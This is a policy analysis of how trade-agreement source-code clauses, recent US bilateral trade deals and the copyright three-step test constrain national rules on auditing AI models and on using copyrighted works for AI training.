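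### How the clauses differ

The main clauses share a core prohibition but have very different exceptions. Each protects only software owned by people or companies of another member.

| Agreement | What the clause protects | When authorities may still demand code |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, among Pacific countries and Britain (Article 14.17) | Mass-market software, except software used for critical infrastructure | No exception for regulators, who may order changes to code but not ask to see it |
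| USMCA, among the United States, Mexico and Canada (Article 19.16) | Software, and any algorithm expressed in its source code | For a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case |
| EU–UK (Article 207) | Software | By order of a court or competition authority, to protect the safety of users online, or for certification if the general exceptions justify it |
| EU–Singapore | Software | Under carve-outs for public authorities |
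| India–EU (Article 9.9) | Software, and products containing it | For investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement and court cases with a legitimate policy aim, or to remedy competition problems |

The CPTPP clause is the oldest and gives regulators the least freedom. Its negotiators settled the wording in 2015, before governments were planning to audit AI. Later agreements have longer exceptions. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes the agreement between Britain and Ukraine as significant progress because it lets regulators, courts and designated conformity assessment bodies obtain code before and after a product goes on sale.

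USMCA is unusual in mentioning algorithms, which it defines as any set sequence of steps for solving a problem or producing a result. The EU's agreements with Britain and Japan do not mention them. Irion doubts that this difference matters much, because an algorithm written in source code already counts as source code.

The EU–Singapore agreement took effect in February 2026 (Geist, 2026, *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement*), and the EU signed a similar one with South Korea in June. In *Digital Trade Agreements*, a paper for the campaign network European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2025) warns that source code clauses could obstruct enforcement of the AI Act, and doubts that exceptions for public authorities would work well in practice.

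*How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the India–EU text, released in February 2026. It argues that the exceptions would let Indian regulators examine code only once a case was under way. That reading is open to challenge, because the exceptions include inspections and examinations, which need not follow an accident. Jones and colleagues also read similar words in the British agreement with Ukraine as allowing checks before release.

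Kushe also argues that the EU can still scrutinise AI under Article 74 of its Act, while India cannot do the same to European software. Legally, however, the clause binds both sides, and the EU could not use its AI Act to excuse a breach. The imbalance is practical, because the EU passed its law first and drafted it with such clauses in mind, whereas India would have to make any future audit law comply with a commitment it has already made.

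### Weights, training data and test access

Treaties generally do not define "source code of software", so it is unclear whether the term covers a language model's weights. This matters a great deal because the program that runs the model is fairly short, and most of what the model can do depends on its weights.

A model's weights probably do not count as source code. Programmers write source code in a programming language, and a computer translates it into instructions it can execute, whereas weights are numbers that training produces and the program uses in its calculations. Jones and colleagues are less sure. They report that computer scientists have no settled definition of source code, that people often use "code" to refer to machine-learning models, and that a panel might therefore read the clause to include algorithms, training data and datasets. Irion argues that code written by a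 machine can still be source code. That seems right for a program that an AI system writes, but it does not make weights source code.

A developer would have a somewhat better argument under USMCA that model weights are protected. The weights and program together determine the steps by which a model produces an answer, and those steps resemble what the treaty defines as an algorithm. But USMCA protects only an algorithm "expressed in that source code", and the weights are in a separate file.

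The Commission also seems to distinguish source code from model weights. It has separate powers to evaluate general-purpose models, and its draft rules for using those powers list the two as separate items, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, reports that the draft would also cover the infrastructure that hosts a model.

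Training data is easier to classify. A collection of books or photographs contains no instructions to a computer unless it includes software, but the scripts a developer uses to filter the collection are source code. The AI Act's generous rule on datasets suggests that EU lawmakers saw no serious conflict with their trade promises.

Access for testing is more contested. Outside evaluators usually send prompts to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program communicate with another. Irion argued in a 2021 study for German consumer groups that the clause would also protect APIs, since developers write them in source code. Jones and colleagues think that even a fairly narrow reading could include them. This argument is weak for ordinary testing, because an evaluator who sends a prompt sees the answer and not the code behind the interface. It is stronger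 against a law requiring developers to reveal how their interfaces work. Jones and colleagues recommend that treaties expressly exclude APIs.

If this narrower reading is right, source-code clauses restrict safety regulators less than they appear to. An inspector could hardly tell from the source code whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but might find out by testing the model or studying its weights. Code is more useful for exposing what a developer did deliberately. Irion gives the example of American academics who found the section of code that Volkswagen used to cheat on diesel emissions tests. Training code might similarly show that an AI developer had rewarded a model for behaviour the developer publicly disowned.

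### An audit, an accident and an outside researcher

Suppose country A, whose testing rule would have a fair chance of being upheld under WTO law, also requires every developer to show its source code to A's AI institute before each release.

This routine audit would be hardest to defend under CPTPP, at least for a popular chatbot, which surely counts as mass-market software. A would have to rely on the general exceptions. A model built for a single bank might fall outside the clause. Under USMCA, A could call each audit a "specific" inspection, but a requirement that applies to every release hardly seems specific, and critics have complained that the exception leaves no room for such checks. Under the EU–UK agreement, A could argue that it was protecting users online. This argument would work better for a chatbot than for a model that controls factory machines, for which A would probably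 need the general exceptions. The UK–Ukraine agreement allows the audit, and the EU–Singapore agreement probably does if a public authority carries it out.

A government could avoid most of these difficulties by asking for documents, data and tests before source code, as the AI Act provides. None of the clauses clearly forbids that.

A has much more freedom after an accident. If a medical model recommends a fatal dose, USMCA and the India–EU text both let a regulator demand the code for its investigation. Under the EU–UK agreement, a court could order disclosure, but a health regulator might struggle to show that it was protecting users online. CPTPP has no exception for investigations, but it only forbids governments from demanding code as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use of software. A could argue that an inquiry into a past death imposes no such condition, but this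 argument would fail if A banned the model until the developer handed over the code.

An inquiry also needs the version of the code that was in use at the time of the accident, which the developer may have changed since. USMCA lets authorities order a company to preserve code. Kushe criticises the India–EU agreement because it has no provision for preserving code or the logs that record how a system behaved.

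The exceptions help outside researchers least. If A gave accredited academics a legal right to inspect the code of widely used models, no exception in the table would clearly apply, because the exceptions cover regulators, courts and other public authorities. Jones and colleagues point out that even the British agreement with Ukraine leaves out trade unions and consumer organisations that want to examine a system before anyone uses it. Developers may still give researchers access voluntarily. A's institute could also appoint an academic as its own expert, bound to secrecy, but it would then choose the researcher and control what they could publish.

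Irion went further in 2022, arguing that the clause would conflict with the EU's proposed Digital Services Act, which would give approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms. The EU adopted the law that year. Irion's objection depends on treating API access as access to source code, which is the weaker part of the critics' case.

### Whether the exceptions are enough

Critics' best argument is that treaties are slow to change, so governments are limiting their future audit methods before they know which ones work. This argument holds even if some of the disputed readings are wrong. Jones and colleagues write that nobody yet knows what an effective audit of a large model will require, or how much a developer will have to disclose. If auditors have to rely on shallow tests in the meantime, a poor audit can make the public trust a dangerous system.

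The critics also doubt that the clause achieves much. According to Jones and colleagues, governments that force companies to disclose technology have not agreed to it. A company normally cannot invoke the clause directly when a government demands its code. Copyright and trade-secret law already protect software, and companies can enforce those rights themselves. Irion would put any further protection in TRIPS, alongside the existing rules on software.

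Defenders of the source-code clause can fairly reply that it fills a gap in TRIPS. TRIPS requires governments to protect trade secrets against dishonest commercial use, but it does not generally stop them from demanding a secret as a condition of a licence. Preventing disclosure also matters more than compensating for it, because a company cannot recover a secret once a competitor has learned it. A regulator in a country with a state-backed AI industry might be pressed to share what it saw, and a foreign developer could find the leak very hard to prove.

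Defenders of the clauses also argue that the exceptions are sufficient. The AI Act gives authorities access to code, and a staged procedure is sensible policy even without a treaty, since regulators should not collect valuable secrets they do not need. Jones and colleagues quote some trade lawyers who advise regulators to demand code only in exceptional, high-risk cases and to state clearly what level of protection they want. Article 74(13) of the Act comes close to following that advice.

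This defence works well for the EU, which had specialist trade officials to check its draft and could rely on fairly recent exceptions. It works less well for a CPTPP member with a small regulator and no exception for investigations. It also does little for independent auditors, whom Britain and others hope to rely on. Jones and colleagues would prefer to drop the clause and strengthen the rules on trade secrets. Failing that, they want a narrow definition of source code, an exception for assessments carried out "by or on behalf of" a regulator, and a broad carve-out like the one the EU uses for personal data. The narrower changes would burden honest developers very little if the duty of confidentiality also covered the auditors.

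### Clauses still open to change

Canada and the EU concluded a digital trade agreement on 30 October 2026. Geist wrote a few days later that lawyers were still checking the text and that officials were unlikely to release it for months. He expects the agreement to follow the EU–Singapore model, which protects companies against forced disclosure of source code. If so, Canada would have made commitments on source code in three agreements, each with different exceptions, and a Canadian AI law would have to satisfy all three.

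The European Parliament has demanded that future trade agreements preserve the technical access regulators need to enforce the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on Commission to assess impact of trade agreements*. The India–EU agreement provides for a review after five years, when India could seek an explicit right to audit algorithms.

AI transparency was one of the disputed subjects when USMCA came up for joint review in July 2026, and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that month to what AI companies were seeking. The word "specific" in the clause's exception matters to regulators because the three governments could more easily defend routine inspections without it. If they extended the clause to model weights, they would protect the part of a model that safety inspectors most need to examine.

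## American trade deals that restrict partners' digital rules

Since October 2025 the United States has signed bilateral trade deals that limit which digital rules its partners may adopt. The deals grew out of the tariffs that President Trump announced on 2 April 2025 in Executive Order 14257, with rates running from 10 per cent for Argentina to 49 per cent for Cambodia. A government that signed got a lower rate or exemptions for some of its exports. In return, it promised to change its laws on subjects from halal certification to cloud computing.

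Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade deals with the United States in October 2025, and El Salvador, Guatemala, Argentina and Indonesia followed in January and February 2026. By August there were ten such agreements, according to *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

Almost all the evidence on how these deals work concerns taxes on digital services and rules for online platforms. The main text of the Malaysian agreement does not mention AI, but a model that customers use over the internet is a digital service, so the same promises would apply to a law regulating it.

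American pressure on digital rules comes in three forms, which differ in legal force:

- **A binding clause**, like those in the six agreements, creates a legal duty once the agreement takes effect, and the duty outlasts the government that accepted it.
- **A non-binding framework**, like the one the EU accepted in August 2025, records what governments intend to do.
- **A tariff threat** needs no agreement at all. In August 2025 Trump threatened "additional tariffs" on countries with digital taxes or regulations, as CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* recounts. CSIS, a Washington think tank, published that analysis in March 2026.

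### The promise not to discriminate

All six agreements contain a digital non-discrimination clause. Article 3.2 of Malaysia's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, available from the country's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, bars Malaysia from adopting "measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services" or against American products delivered online. Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala and Indonesia accepted the same wording, and Argentina's version differs by one word.

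In a separate article, each country promised not to impose digital services taxes "that discriminate against U.S. companies in law or in fact". A tax discriminates in law if the statute treats American companies worse, and in fact if the statute is neutral but the burden falls mainly on American companies. A tax on every company with global revenue above €750 million, for example, could discriminate in fact if most of the companies paying it are American.

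The clause on digital services omits the words "in law or in fact". A partner could argue that the drafters left them out deliberately, so that only open discrimination counts. The United States would reply that "discriminate" normally covers discrimination both in law and in fact, as it does in WTO law. Even the tax article is unclear. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, raises the questions of whether a discriminatory effect is enough or the government must also have intended it, and whether a legitimate purpose can excuse it. Because Malaysia and Cambodia made the same promise about value-added taxes, Bloomberg Government's *How Do US-Asia Trade Agreements Affect DSTs, FDDEI and VAT?* raises the question of whether an ordinary value-added tax might discriminate in fact.

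The United States has interpreted discrimination broadly before. In 2019 its trade office concluded that France's digital services tax discriminated against American companies, partly because of revenue thresholds that applied to companies of every nationality.

If Malaysia required a safety test for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing, most of the developers affected would be American, and some would be Chinese. The rule would not discriminate in law, but the United States could argue that it discriminated in practice. Under the WTO's TBT Agreement, Malaysia could answer that the disadvantage to American developers came entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The bilateral agreement does not include this legal test. It recognises each side's WTO rights, including rights to pursue public policy objectives, but it contains no list of general exceptions like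 GATT's.

### Malaysia's right to regulate

Only Malaysia obtained a footnote to the non-discrimination clause: "For greater certainty, Malaysia has the right to regulate in the public interest." Treaty drafters use "for greater certainty" to clarify what a clause already means, and seldom to create an exception. The footnote therefore helps Malaysia argue that a rule with a real public purpose is not discriminatory, but it probably would not excuse a discriminatory rule.

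CSIS infers that the United States tightened its wording in later negotiations, because other agreements lack the footnote in Malaysia's. That may be true of the 2026 agreements, but Cambodia signed its agreement on the same day as Malaysia, and that agreement also lacks the footnote.

Other articles of the Malaysian agreement could matter more for AI safety, because they apply even to rules that treat all countries alike. Article 2.2 requires Malaysia to admit, without further conformity assessment, American goods that meet American or international standards. Malaysia could breach this article by testing the AI inside American robots, even if it tested robots from every country.

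Article 3.4 reaches further than most source-code clauses. It bars Malaysia from making Americans hand over technology, production processes or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. Model weights fit that description much better than they fit "source code". The exception for specific investigations covers only source code and algorithms, so a Malaysian regulator investigating an accident could demand the code but would have a weaker claim to the weights if it made access to them a condition of staying on the market.

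The agreement also makes Malaysia's rules stricter in one respect. Article 5.2 requires the country to align with all American export controls in force, including those on advanced AI chips. Trade deals can evidently spread AI controls as well as limit them, when the stronger party wants that.

The six agreements differ in what they add to the common clause. CCIA and *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* show the texts side by side.

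| Country | Notable extra terms | Takes effect after both governments give notice |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Extends to the United States its services promises to other countries, except those within ASEAN; must consult before a digital trade deal that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" | 60 days |
| Cambodia | No new discriminatory barriers to services; no digital competition regime that "unreasonably or unjustifiably restricts U.S. commerce"; must consult as Malaysia must | At once |
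| Indonesia | Must also address existing barriers to services; must "communicate" before such a digital trade deal | 90 days |
| Argentina | Must also address existing barriers to services | 60 days |
| Guatemala | The United States may terminate if Guatemala signs a digital trade deal with "certain countries" | 30 days |
| El Salvador | None of these | 5 days |

### Singling out Americans, or regulating large firms

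The American complaint is that governments can single out American companies without naming them. *Defending American Tech in Global Markets*, by ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, makes this case. Its main example is the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how very large platforms, called gatekeepers, treat their users and rivals. The Act's criteria include €7.5 billion in annual European turnover, €75 billion in market value and 45 million monthly users in the EU. ITIF counts five American companies among the seven gatekeepers and argues that legislators chose the criteria to fit the companies they wanted to regulate.

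ITIF also notes that American companies had paid 83 per cent of all fines under the EU's privacy law by April 2025, although they supplied only 10 per cent of the EU's imports of information and communications services.

Defenders of these laws reply that they apply to large firms because a platform with 45 million users can shut a small business out of its market, while one with 45,000 cannot. The Act also covers ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The comparison of fines with imports is weak because American companies serve many Europeans through Irish subsidiaries, whose sales are not all imports. American companies' share of Europeans' personal data would be a better measure.

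According to ITIF, Andreas Schwab, who steered the DMA through the European Parliament, said he wanted the law to focus on the five largest firms and not to add a European gatekeeper just to please the United States. ITIF takes this as proof that the law targets American firms, but it could equally mean that Schwab refused to choose companies by nationality.

The reply is stronger for AI safety rules, provided that the threshold tracks the danger. The computing power used to train a model is an imperfect guide to what the model can do, but a much better one than the developer's revenue. American legislators also use size thresholds. California's 2025 law on advanced AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so US officials would find it awkward to call a similar foreign threshold discriminatory.

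### Enforcement without a tribunal

None of the six agreements provides for a panel or arbitrators to rule on disputes. A government that thinks its partner has broken a promise should seek consultations "when practicable", and may then "take action" in accordance with its own law. The complaining government therefore decides for itself whether there was a breach and how severe the penalty should be.

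The wording is mutual, so Malaysia could also act against the United States, but it has much less leverage. All the agreements except Cambodia's also state that nothing in them prevents either side from imposing further tariffs, for instance to remedy unfair trade practices, so a partner that keeps all its commitments could still face a new tariff.

A concession to the United States may also benefit companies from other countries. Wong (2025) reported that Malaysia agreed to stop requiring American technology companies to pay 6 per cent into a domestic fund. For services, WTO most-favoured-nation rules would normally entitle Japanese and Chinese companies to the same relief. If the United States persuaded a partner to exempt American developers from an AI test, the partner might have to exempt developers from all other WTO members too.

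CSIS found in March 2026 that none of the six agreements had entered into force. Malaysia's agreement was still not in force in mid-July, when its trade minister promised to consult MPs before deciding whether to ratify it (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). Five opposition MPs had already sued over the deal, and the government was trying to have their case struck out (The Star, *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal*, 2026).

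Guatemala's agreement was also still pending in July, according to Prensa Libre's *Sectores productores y exportadores a la expectativa por próximas decisiones arancelarias* (2026). Canal Antigua's *Guatemala por completar 101 compromisos en acuerdo arancelario con EE. UU* (2026) reported that the government had completed 44 of the 145 required actions by September. In late October, business groups warned that the government still had to reform 20 laws.

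It is less clear whether the other four agreements have taken effect since March. In July the United States expanded duty-free entry for Argentine products to 2,212 tariff lines, including the 1,675 in the agreement, according to MercoPress' *New US tariff scheme expands Argentine zero-duty lines to 2,212* (2026). But the United States can cut its own tariffs without waiting for a treaty, so this does not show that Argentina is already bound by its promises.

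An agreement can influence policy before it takes effect. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. Guatemala's list of actions suggests a more practical effect, since officials are already changing laws to prepare for the agreement.

### Tariffs after the Supreme Court's ruling

Trump based the April 2025 tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that gives presidents wide powers over foreign commerce in an emergency. He could change the rates from one day to the next. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources* that the law does not authorise tariffs.

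The ruling weakened the agreements. Some of them let the United States terminate the deal and restore the April 2025 tariff rate if the partner makes a trade deal with a country that the United States objects to. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* concludes that restoring that rate is presumably no longer lawful. The ruling also gave partners less reason to ratify quickly, because they had made concessions for relief from a tariff that the president had no power to impose. In June, Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that trade with the United States had risen 10.1 per cent in the first four months of the year, although Malaysia had not ratified its deal (The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026)).

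The administration then used other laws to regain much of its leverage. It first used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a tariff of up to 15 per cent for 150 days. As that tariff expired in July, the administration turned to Section 301 of the same Act.

Section 301 lets the trade office investigate foreign practices that are "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burden American commerce. A practice can be unreasonable without breaking any treaty. If the office finds against a country, it can impose tariffs on goods, including goods unrelated to the dispute, or fees and restrictions on services. It must first consult the foreign government and take public comments, so the process is slower than an emergency order. Cambodia's promise not to "unreasonably or unjustifiably" restrict American commerce through digital competition rules resembles the statute's language and would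 make a Section 301 case against Cambodia easier to argue.

The July tariffs hit 60 countries for failing to ban imports made with forced labour, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia among 60 nations hit by new 10pct US tariff* (2026). Malaysia's rate is 10 per cent, lower than its neighbours' rates, but *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) explains that this rate depends on promised forced-labour reforms. Malaysia had already promised to ban these imports in the trade agreement it has not ratified, so Section 301 put pressure on it to carry out part of the deal anyway.

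In November, after an eight-month investigation, the trade office proposed further tariffs on 14 partners over excess industrial capacity. Malaysia is negotiating to keep its total tariff at or below 19 per cent, the rate in its agreement. Cambodia's rate of up to 18 per cent could rise if talks go badly (The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026)). A senior American official expected the tariffs to start in January at the earliest (Free Malaysia Today's *AS umum cadangan tarif baharu terhadap rakan dagang utama termasuk Malaysia* (2026)).

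The two investigations, though not about digital rules, show that the United States can still raise tariffs on many countries at once if it first spends some months preparing the case.

### Partners with more to bargain with

The six signatories are small digital markets that depended on tariff relief. Larger partners conceded less in writing, and their concessions varied considerably.

Washington wanted the **EU** to weaken the DMA and the Digital Services Act, its law on harmful content and online platforms. In their August 2025 framework, the two sides committed only to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not make streaming and other online services pay fees to telecoms networks. The Commission insisted that the two laws were not part of the negotiations. The European Parliament approved the deal's tariff terms in June 2026 by 440 votes to 151,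 and American tariffs on most EU exports are now capped at 15 per cent. *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington has tied further tariff relief to how the EU enforces its platform laws. In December 2025 the American trade office had threatened European service companies with fees or restrictions and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target.

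The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in July 2026. American officials and companies had criticised the Act, but dozens of European companies had also asked for a pause, and the Commission said the delay was needed because the technical standards were not ready. Trade pressure may have contributed, but there is no good evidence that it was the main cause.

**South Korea** faced demands to drop a proposed law on how platforms treat the merchants who use them. In a non-binding deal of November 2025, it agreed to ensure that its digital laws, including platform regulation, do not discriminate against American companies or create "unnecessary barriers" for them. Its general AI law took effect on schedule in January 2026. The government promised at least a year without fines, saying this would give companies time to adapt.

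**Brazil** pressed ahead with digital regulation despite American pressure. The United States opened a Section 301 investigation in July 2025 into subjects that included digital trade and electronic payments. Two months later, Brazil's government sent Congress a bill on digital competition, which it had not withdrawn by March 2026, according to CSIS. The United States then imposed an extra 25 per cent duty, which Brazil is now challenging at the WTO. The investigation also covered matters such as ethanol and deforestation, so Brazil's digital policies may not be the only reason for the duty. Brazil's separate AI bill had passed the Senate in December 2024 and was already waiting in the lower house when the investigation began, so tariffs cannot fully explain that bill's delay.

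**Canada** made the clearest concession on a single measure. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. No treaty clause was involved. The review of USMCA has since given the United States another opportunity to press for digital changes. Canada's proposed AI and Data Act had lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, before Trump took office.

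**Britain** kept its digital services tax in the trade deal it announced with the United States in May 2025, and agreed to negotiate on digital trade. In September the two governments signed a non-binding Technology Prosperity Deal to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. It supports joint work by their AI testing institutes and favours "pro-innovation" regulation, but it does not require Britain to drop any law. The United States suspended the deal that December, reportedly because it wanted more progress on trade issues, including the digital tax and food standards.

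Britain is also the most likely example of a country delaying an AI law to please Washington. In February 2025, three months before the trade deal, newspapers reported that ministers had put off a promised AI bill partly to stay aligned with the new administration. If the reports are right, the hope of good relations was enough to delay the bill, without a treaty clause or a formal tariff case.

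## Copyright treaties and national rules on AI training data

American trade deals mostly discourage governments from imposing strict rules on AI developers, but copyright treaties can prevent overly lenient ones, because they restrict when a government may let developers copy books, songs and pictures without the owners' permission.

### What Berne and TRIPS leave open

Berne and TRIPS guarantee foreign authors national treatment, protection without formalities and minimum rights. The most important right for training is control over copying "in any manner or form", which Berne's members added in 1967.

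These rights are minimums, so a country may protect authors more. The treaties leave most decisions about exceptions to national law. Berne lists a few exceptions, such as quotation, but none for training a computer program. For other copying, Berne sets a general three-step test, which Article 13 of TRIPS extends to owners' other exclusive rights. Under this test, a country may make exceptions only for "certain special cases", the exceptions must not interfere with the work's "normal exploitation", and they must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests.

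Some scholars think the three-step test does not apply to training. *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test* argues that copies made for text and data mining (analysing works by computer) may fall outside the international copying right. Supporters can point to a 1996 conference on a new copyright treaty, where Denmark and Sweden said that purely temporary copies were not really reproductions, and to the final treaty, which left out a proposed article that would have covered such copies.

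That helps a developer whose copies last only seconds. It seems to help much less with a training set that stays on a disk for months, especially since the same conference adopted a statement that storing a work in digital form is reproduction.

### Music in bars and shops

Only one WTO panel has applied the test to copyright. In 1999 the EU complained about Section 110(5) of the American Copyright Act, which let businesses play radio and television music to customers without paying the songwriters. It contained two exemptions:

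- The business exemption covered bars and restaurants smaller than 3,750 square feet, shops smaller than 2,000, and larger premises that limited their loudspeakers and screens.
- The homestyle exemption covered premises using a single receiver of a kind common in private homes. After an amendment in 1998, both governments agreed that it applied only to dramatic music, such as a broadcast opera.

In June 2000 the WTO panel found that the business exemption failed all three steps and that the homestyle exemption passed them. An exception has to pass every step, and the country relying on it bears the burden of proof.

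At the first step, the panel required an exception to be clearly defined and narrow in reach. It counted the businesses that could use each exemption, whether or not they did, and refused to judge whether the exemption's purpose was good. About 70 per cent of American restaurants, 73 per cent of bars and 45 per cent of shops qualified for the business exemption, which the panel found too many for a special case. No more than 18 per cent of any group was small enough for the homestyle exemption. That exemption's wording was rather vague, but American courts had applied it consistently enough to satisfy the panel.

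Under the second step, an exception fails if the free use competes with the ways owners normally earn money from a right, and so deprives them of "significant or tangible commercial gains". The panel included ways of earning money that were likely to become important. The United States said that owners lost little, because they had licensed less than a fifth of restaurants before the change. The panel replied that past licensing does not define what is normal, since nobody can sell a licence for something the law makes free. It added that a bar might switch from CDs, which it had to pay to play, to the radio. The homestyle exemption passed this step, because owners did not normally license broadcasts of operas to bars.

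The third step permits some harm to copyright owners, but not an exception that causes, or could cause, an unreasonable loss of income. The EU estimated the yearly loss to all owners at $53.65 million, while the United States estimated the loss to European owners at well under $1 million. The panel treated both figures as relevant but adopted neither, and held that the United States had not proved that its exception met the third step.

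Paying authors can help an exception pass the third step but not the second. The panel quoted a photocopying example from the 1967 conference, in which making a very large number of copies may conflict with normal exploitation, and a country then cannot allow it at all. A rather large number for industrial use may be acceptable if the author gets fair payment, and a few copies for private or scientific use may be allowed without payment. A government that wants to let developers train on everything must therefore first show that training does not compete with the normal market for the works.

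### What the breach cost

Arbitrators decided in 2001 that the business exemption cost the EU $1.1 million a year. According to the US Trade Representative's page *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act*, the United States paid $3.3 million into a fund for music copyright holders under a temporary arrangement that ended in December 2004. The page mentions no later payment and lists the case as pending.

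Congress has not brought the law into compliance. Nearly 26 years after the ruling, the United States was still promising to confer with the EU and Congress, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026).

A rich country can evidently leave a copyright breach in place for decades at little cost, even after accepting the ruling. The cost was low partly because the WTO arbitrators counted only the EU's losses, although the panel had considered losses to owners from every country when it decided whether there was a breach. A breach over AI training could cost more, since publishers and record companies now sell licences for that use. The complaining government would still have to estimate the value of licences that developers never bought.

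### Six national rules

| Country | What the law permits | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Any necessary use, including data analysis, where the purpose is not "to personally enjoy or cause another person to enjoy" the expression in the work | Object only if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner" |
| Singapore, section 244 | Copying for "computational data analysis", which includes training a program | Charge for access, because the developer needs lawful access, but not forbid the analysis by contract |
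| EU, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive | Copying "lawfully accessible works" for text and data mining | Opt out, because the exception ends where the owner has "expressly reserved" the use |
| United States, section 107 | "Fair use", which courts judge by weighing four factors, including the effect on the potential market for the work | Sue, and argue that the use is unfair |
| India, proposed | Training on any lawfully accessed work under a compulsory licence | Collect royalties through a central body, but not refuse |
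| Australia | No exception for training | Refuse, or sell a licence |

American law is still unsettled. In June 2025, two California judges held, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, that training on books was fair use, though one added that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had copied Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use remains open. Congress may not step in soon. The head of the US Copyright Office told a hearing in May 2026 that fair use seemed to be working and that new legislation might be premature, according to *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing*.

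India's plan comes from a working paper that a government committee published in December 2025. Parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act to carry it out.

Australia's government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training in October 2025. It asked its Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group to consider paid licensing instead. The group dates from 2023, according to IIPA (2026), an alliance of American copyright industries.

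### Where each rule is weakest

**Japan**'s rule is most open to challenge at the first step, because it covers every kind of user and work, and data analysis is only one example of a permitted purpose. But the rule repeats the third step almost word for word, which already excludes many of the uses a panel would object to. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained in 2024 that a developer may not freely copy a database sold for data analysis, or train a model in order to reproduce the expression in particular works. Maastricht University's *Text- and data mining beyond borders* questions whether the reasoning behind the rule suits generative AI, since people enjoy what the model produces.

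**Singapore** defines its exception more tightly but has a problem at the second step of the three-step test. Copyright owners there can charge for access to a work but not separately for permission to train on it, because contract terms forbidding that use have no effect. As the market for training licences grows, this limit looks increasingly like interference with a normal way of earning money from a work.

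**The EU** has faced the most detailed criticism. *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne* (Bersh, 2024) argues that Article 4 fails the first step because every developer who mines data can use it, and the WTO panel objected to an exemption that covered only 70 per cent of restaurants. This comparison is unfair because every parodist can use an exception for parody, so almost no exception would be special by Bersh's method. The panel compared exempt bars with all bars, and the nearest equivalent would compare data miners with everyone who copies protected works.

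The second step is a greater danger, and Bersh concedes that licensing deals may be making training a normal source of income. Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* points out that if the output of generative AI inevitably conflicts with normal exploitation, countries could not have any exception for training it, even one that required payment to authors.

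European courts could avoid that result by reading the exception narrowly. IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that mining exceptions do not cover everything a developer does. A Munich court ruled similarly in November 2025. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, the court accepted that training generally falls within the exceptions but held that they did not cover the memorisation of song lyrics by OpenAI's models. An Advocate General has since used the three-step test in *Like Company v Google*, a case at the EU's Court of Justice.

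The United States could struggle to show that fair use is "certain", because nobody can list the permitted uses in advance. Its best precedent is the homestyle exemption, which survived because courts had applied its vague wording consistently. American courts have not yet ruled consistently on AI training. If they come to approve most commercial training, fair use will be clearer but much broader.

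**India** would do better on the third step than any of these because its compulsory licence would pay authors, but the licence could still fail the second step. India must also respect national treatment, so if a central body paid only the members of Indian collecting societies, almost any country with a music or film industry could bring a complaint.

**Australia** has no copyright exception for AI training, so it cannot fail the three-step test. It would have difficulty under trade law if it banned models that developers had trained abroad without a licence. A ban based on how a model was trained, and meant to protect authors rather than safety, is hard to justify.

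### Who would complain

The panel noted that WTO rules do not require a complainant to prove a legal interest, so a government does not have to show that its own authors have suffered. Australia could therefore challenge Japan or Singapore, and it is one of the few rich countries that could do so without endangering a training exception of its own. It took part in the Section 110(5) case as a third party and supplied arguments that the EU relied on. It is unclear whether Australia would want a dispute with Japan over this.

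U.S. groups have lobbied their government on both sides. According to Bersh, 24 American creators' groups, including the Authors Guild, urged it in July 2023 to use "all available means" to make the EU comply with Berne. CCIA (2026), the technology trade association, has asked the U.S. trade office to act against foreign rules that it says threaten "the economic viability of U.S. AI exports".

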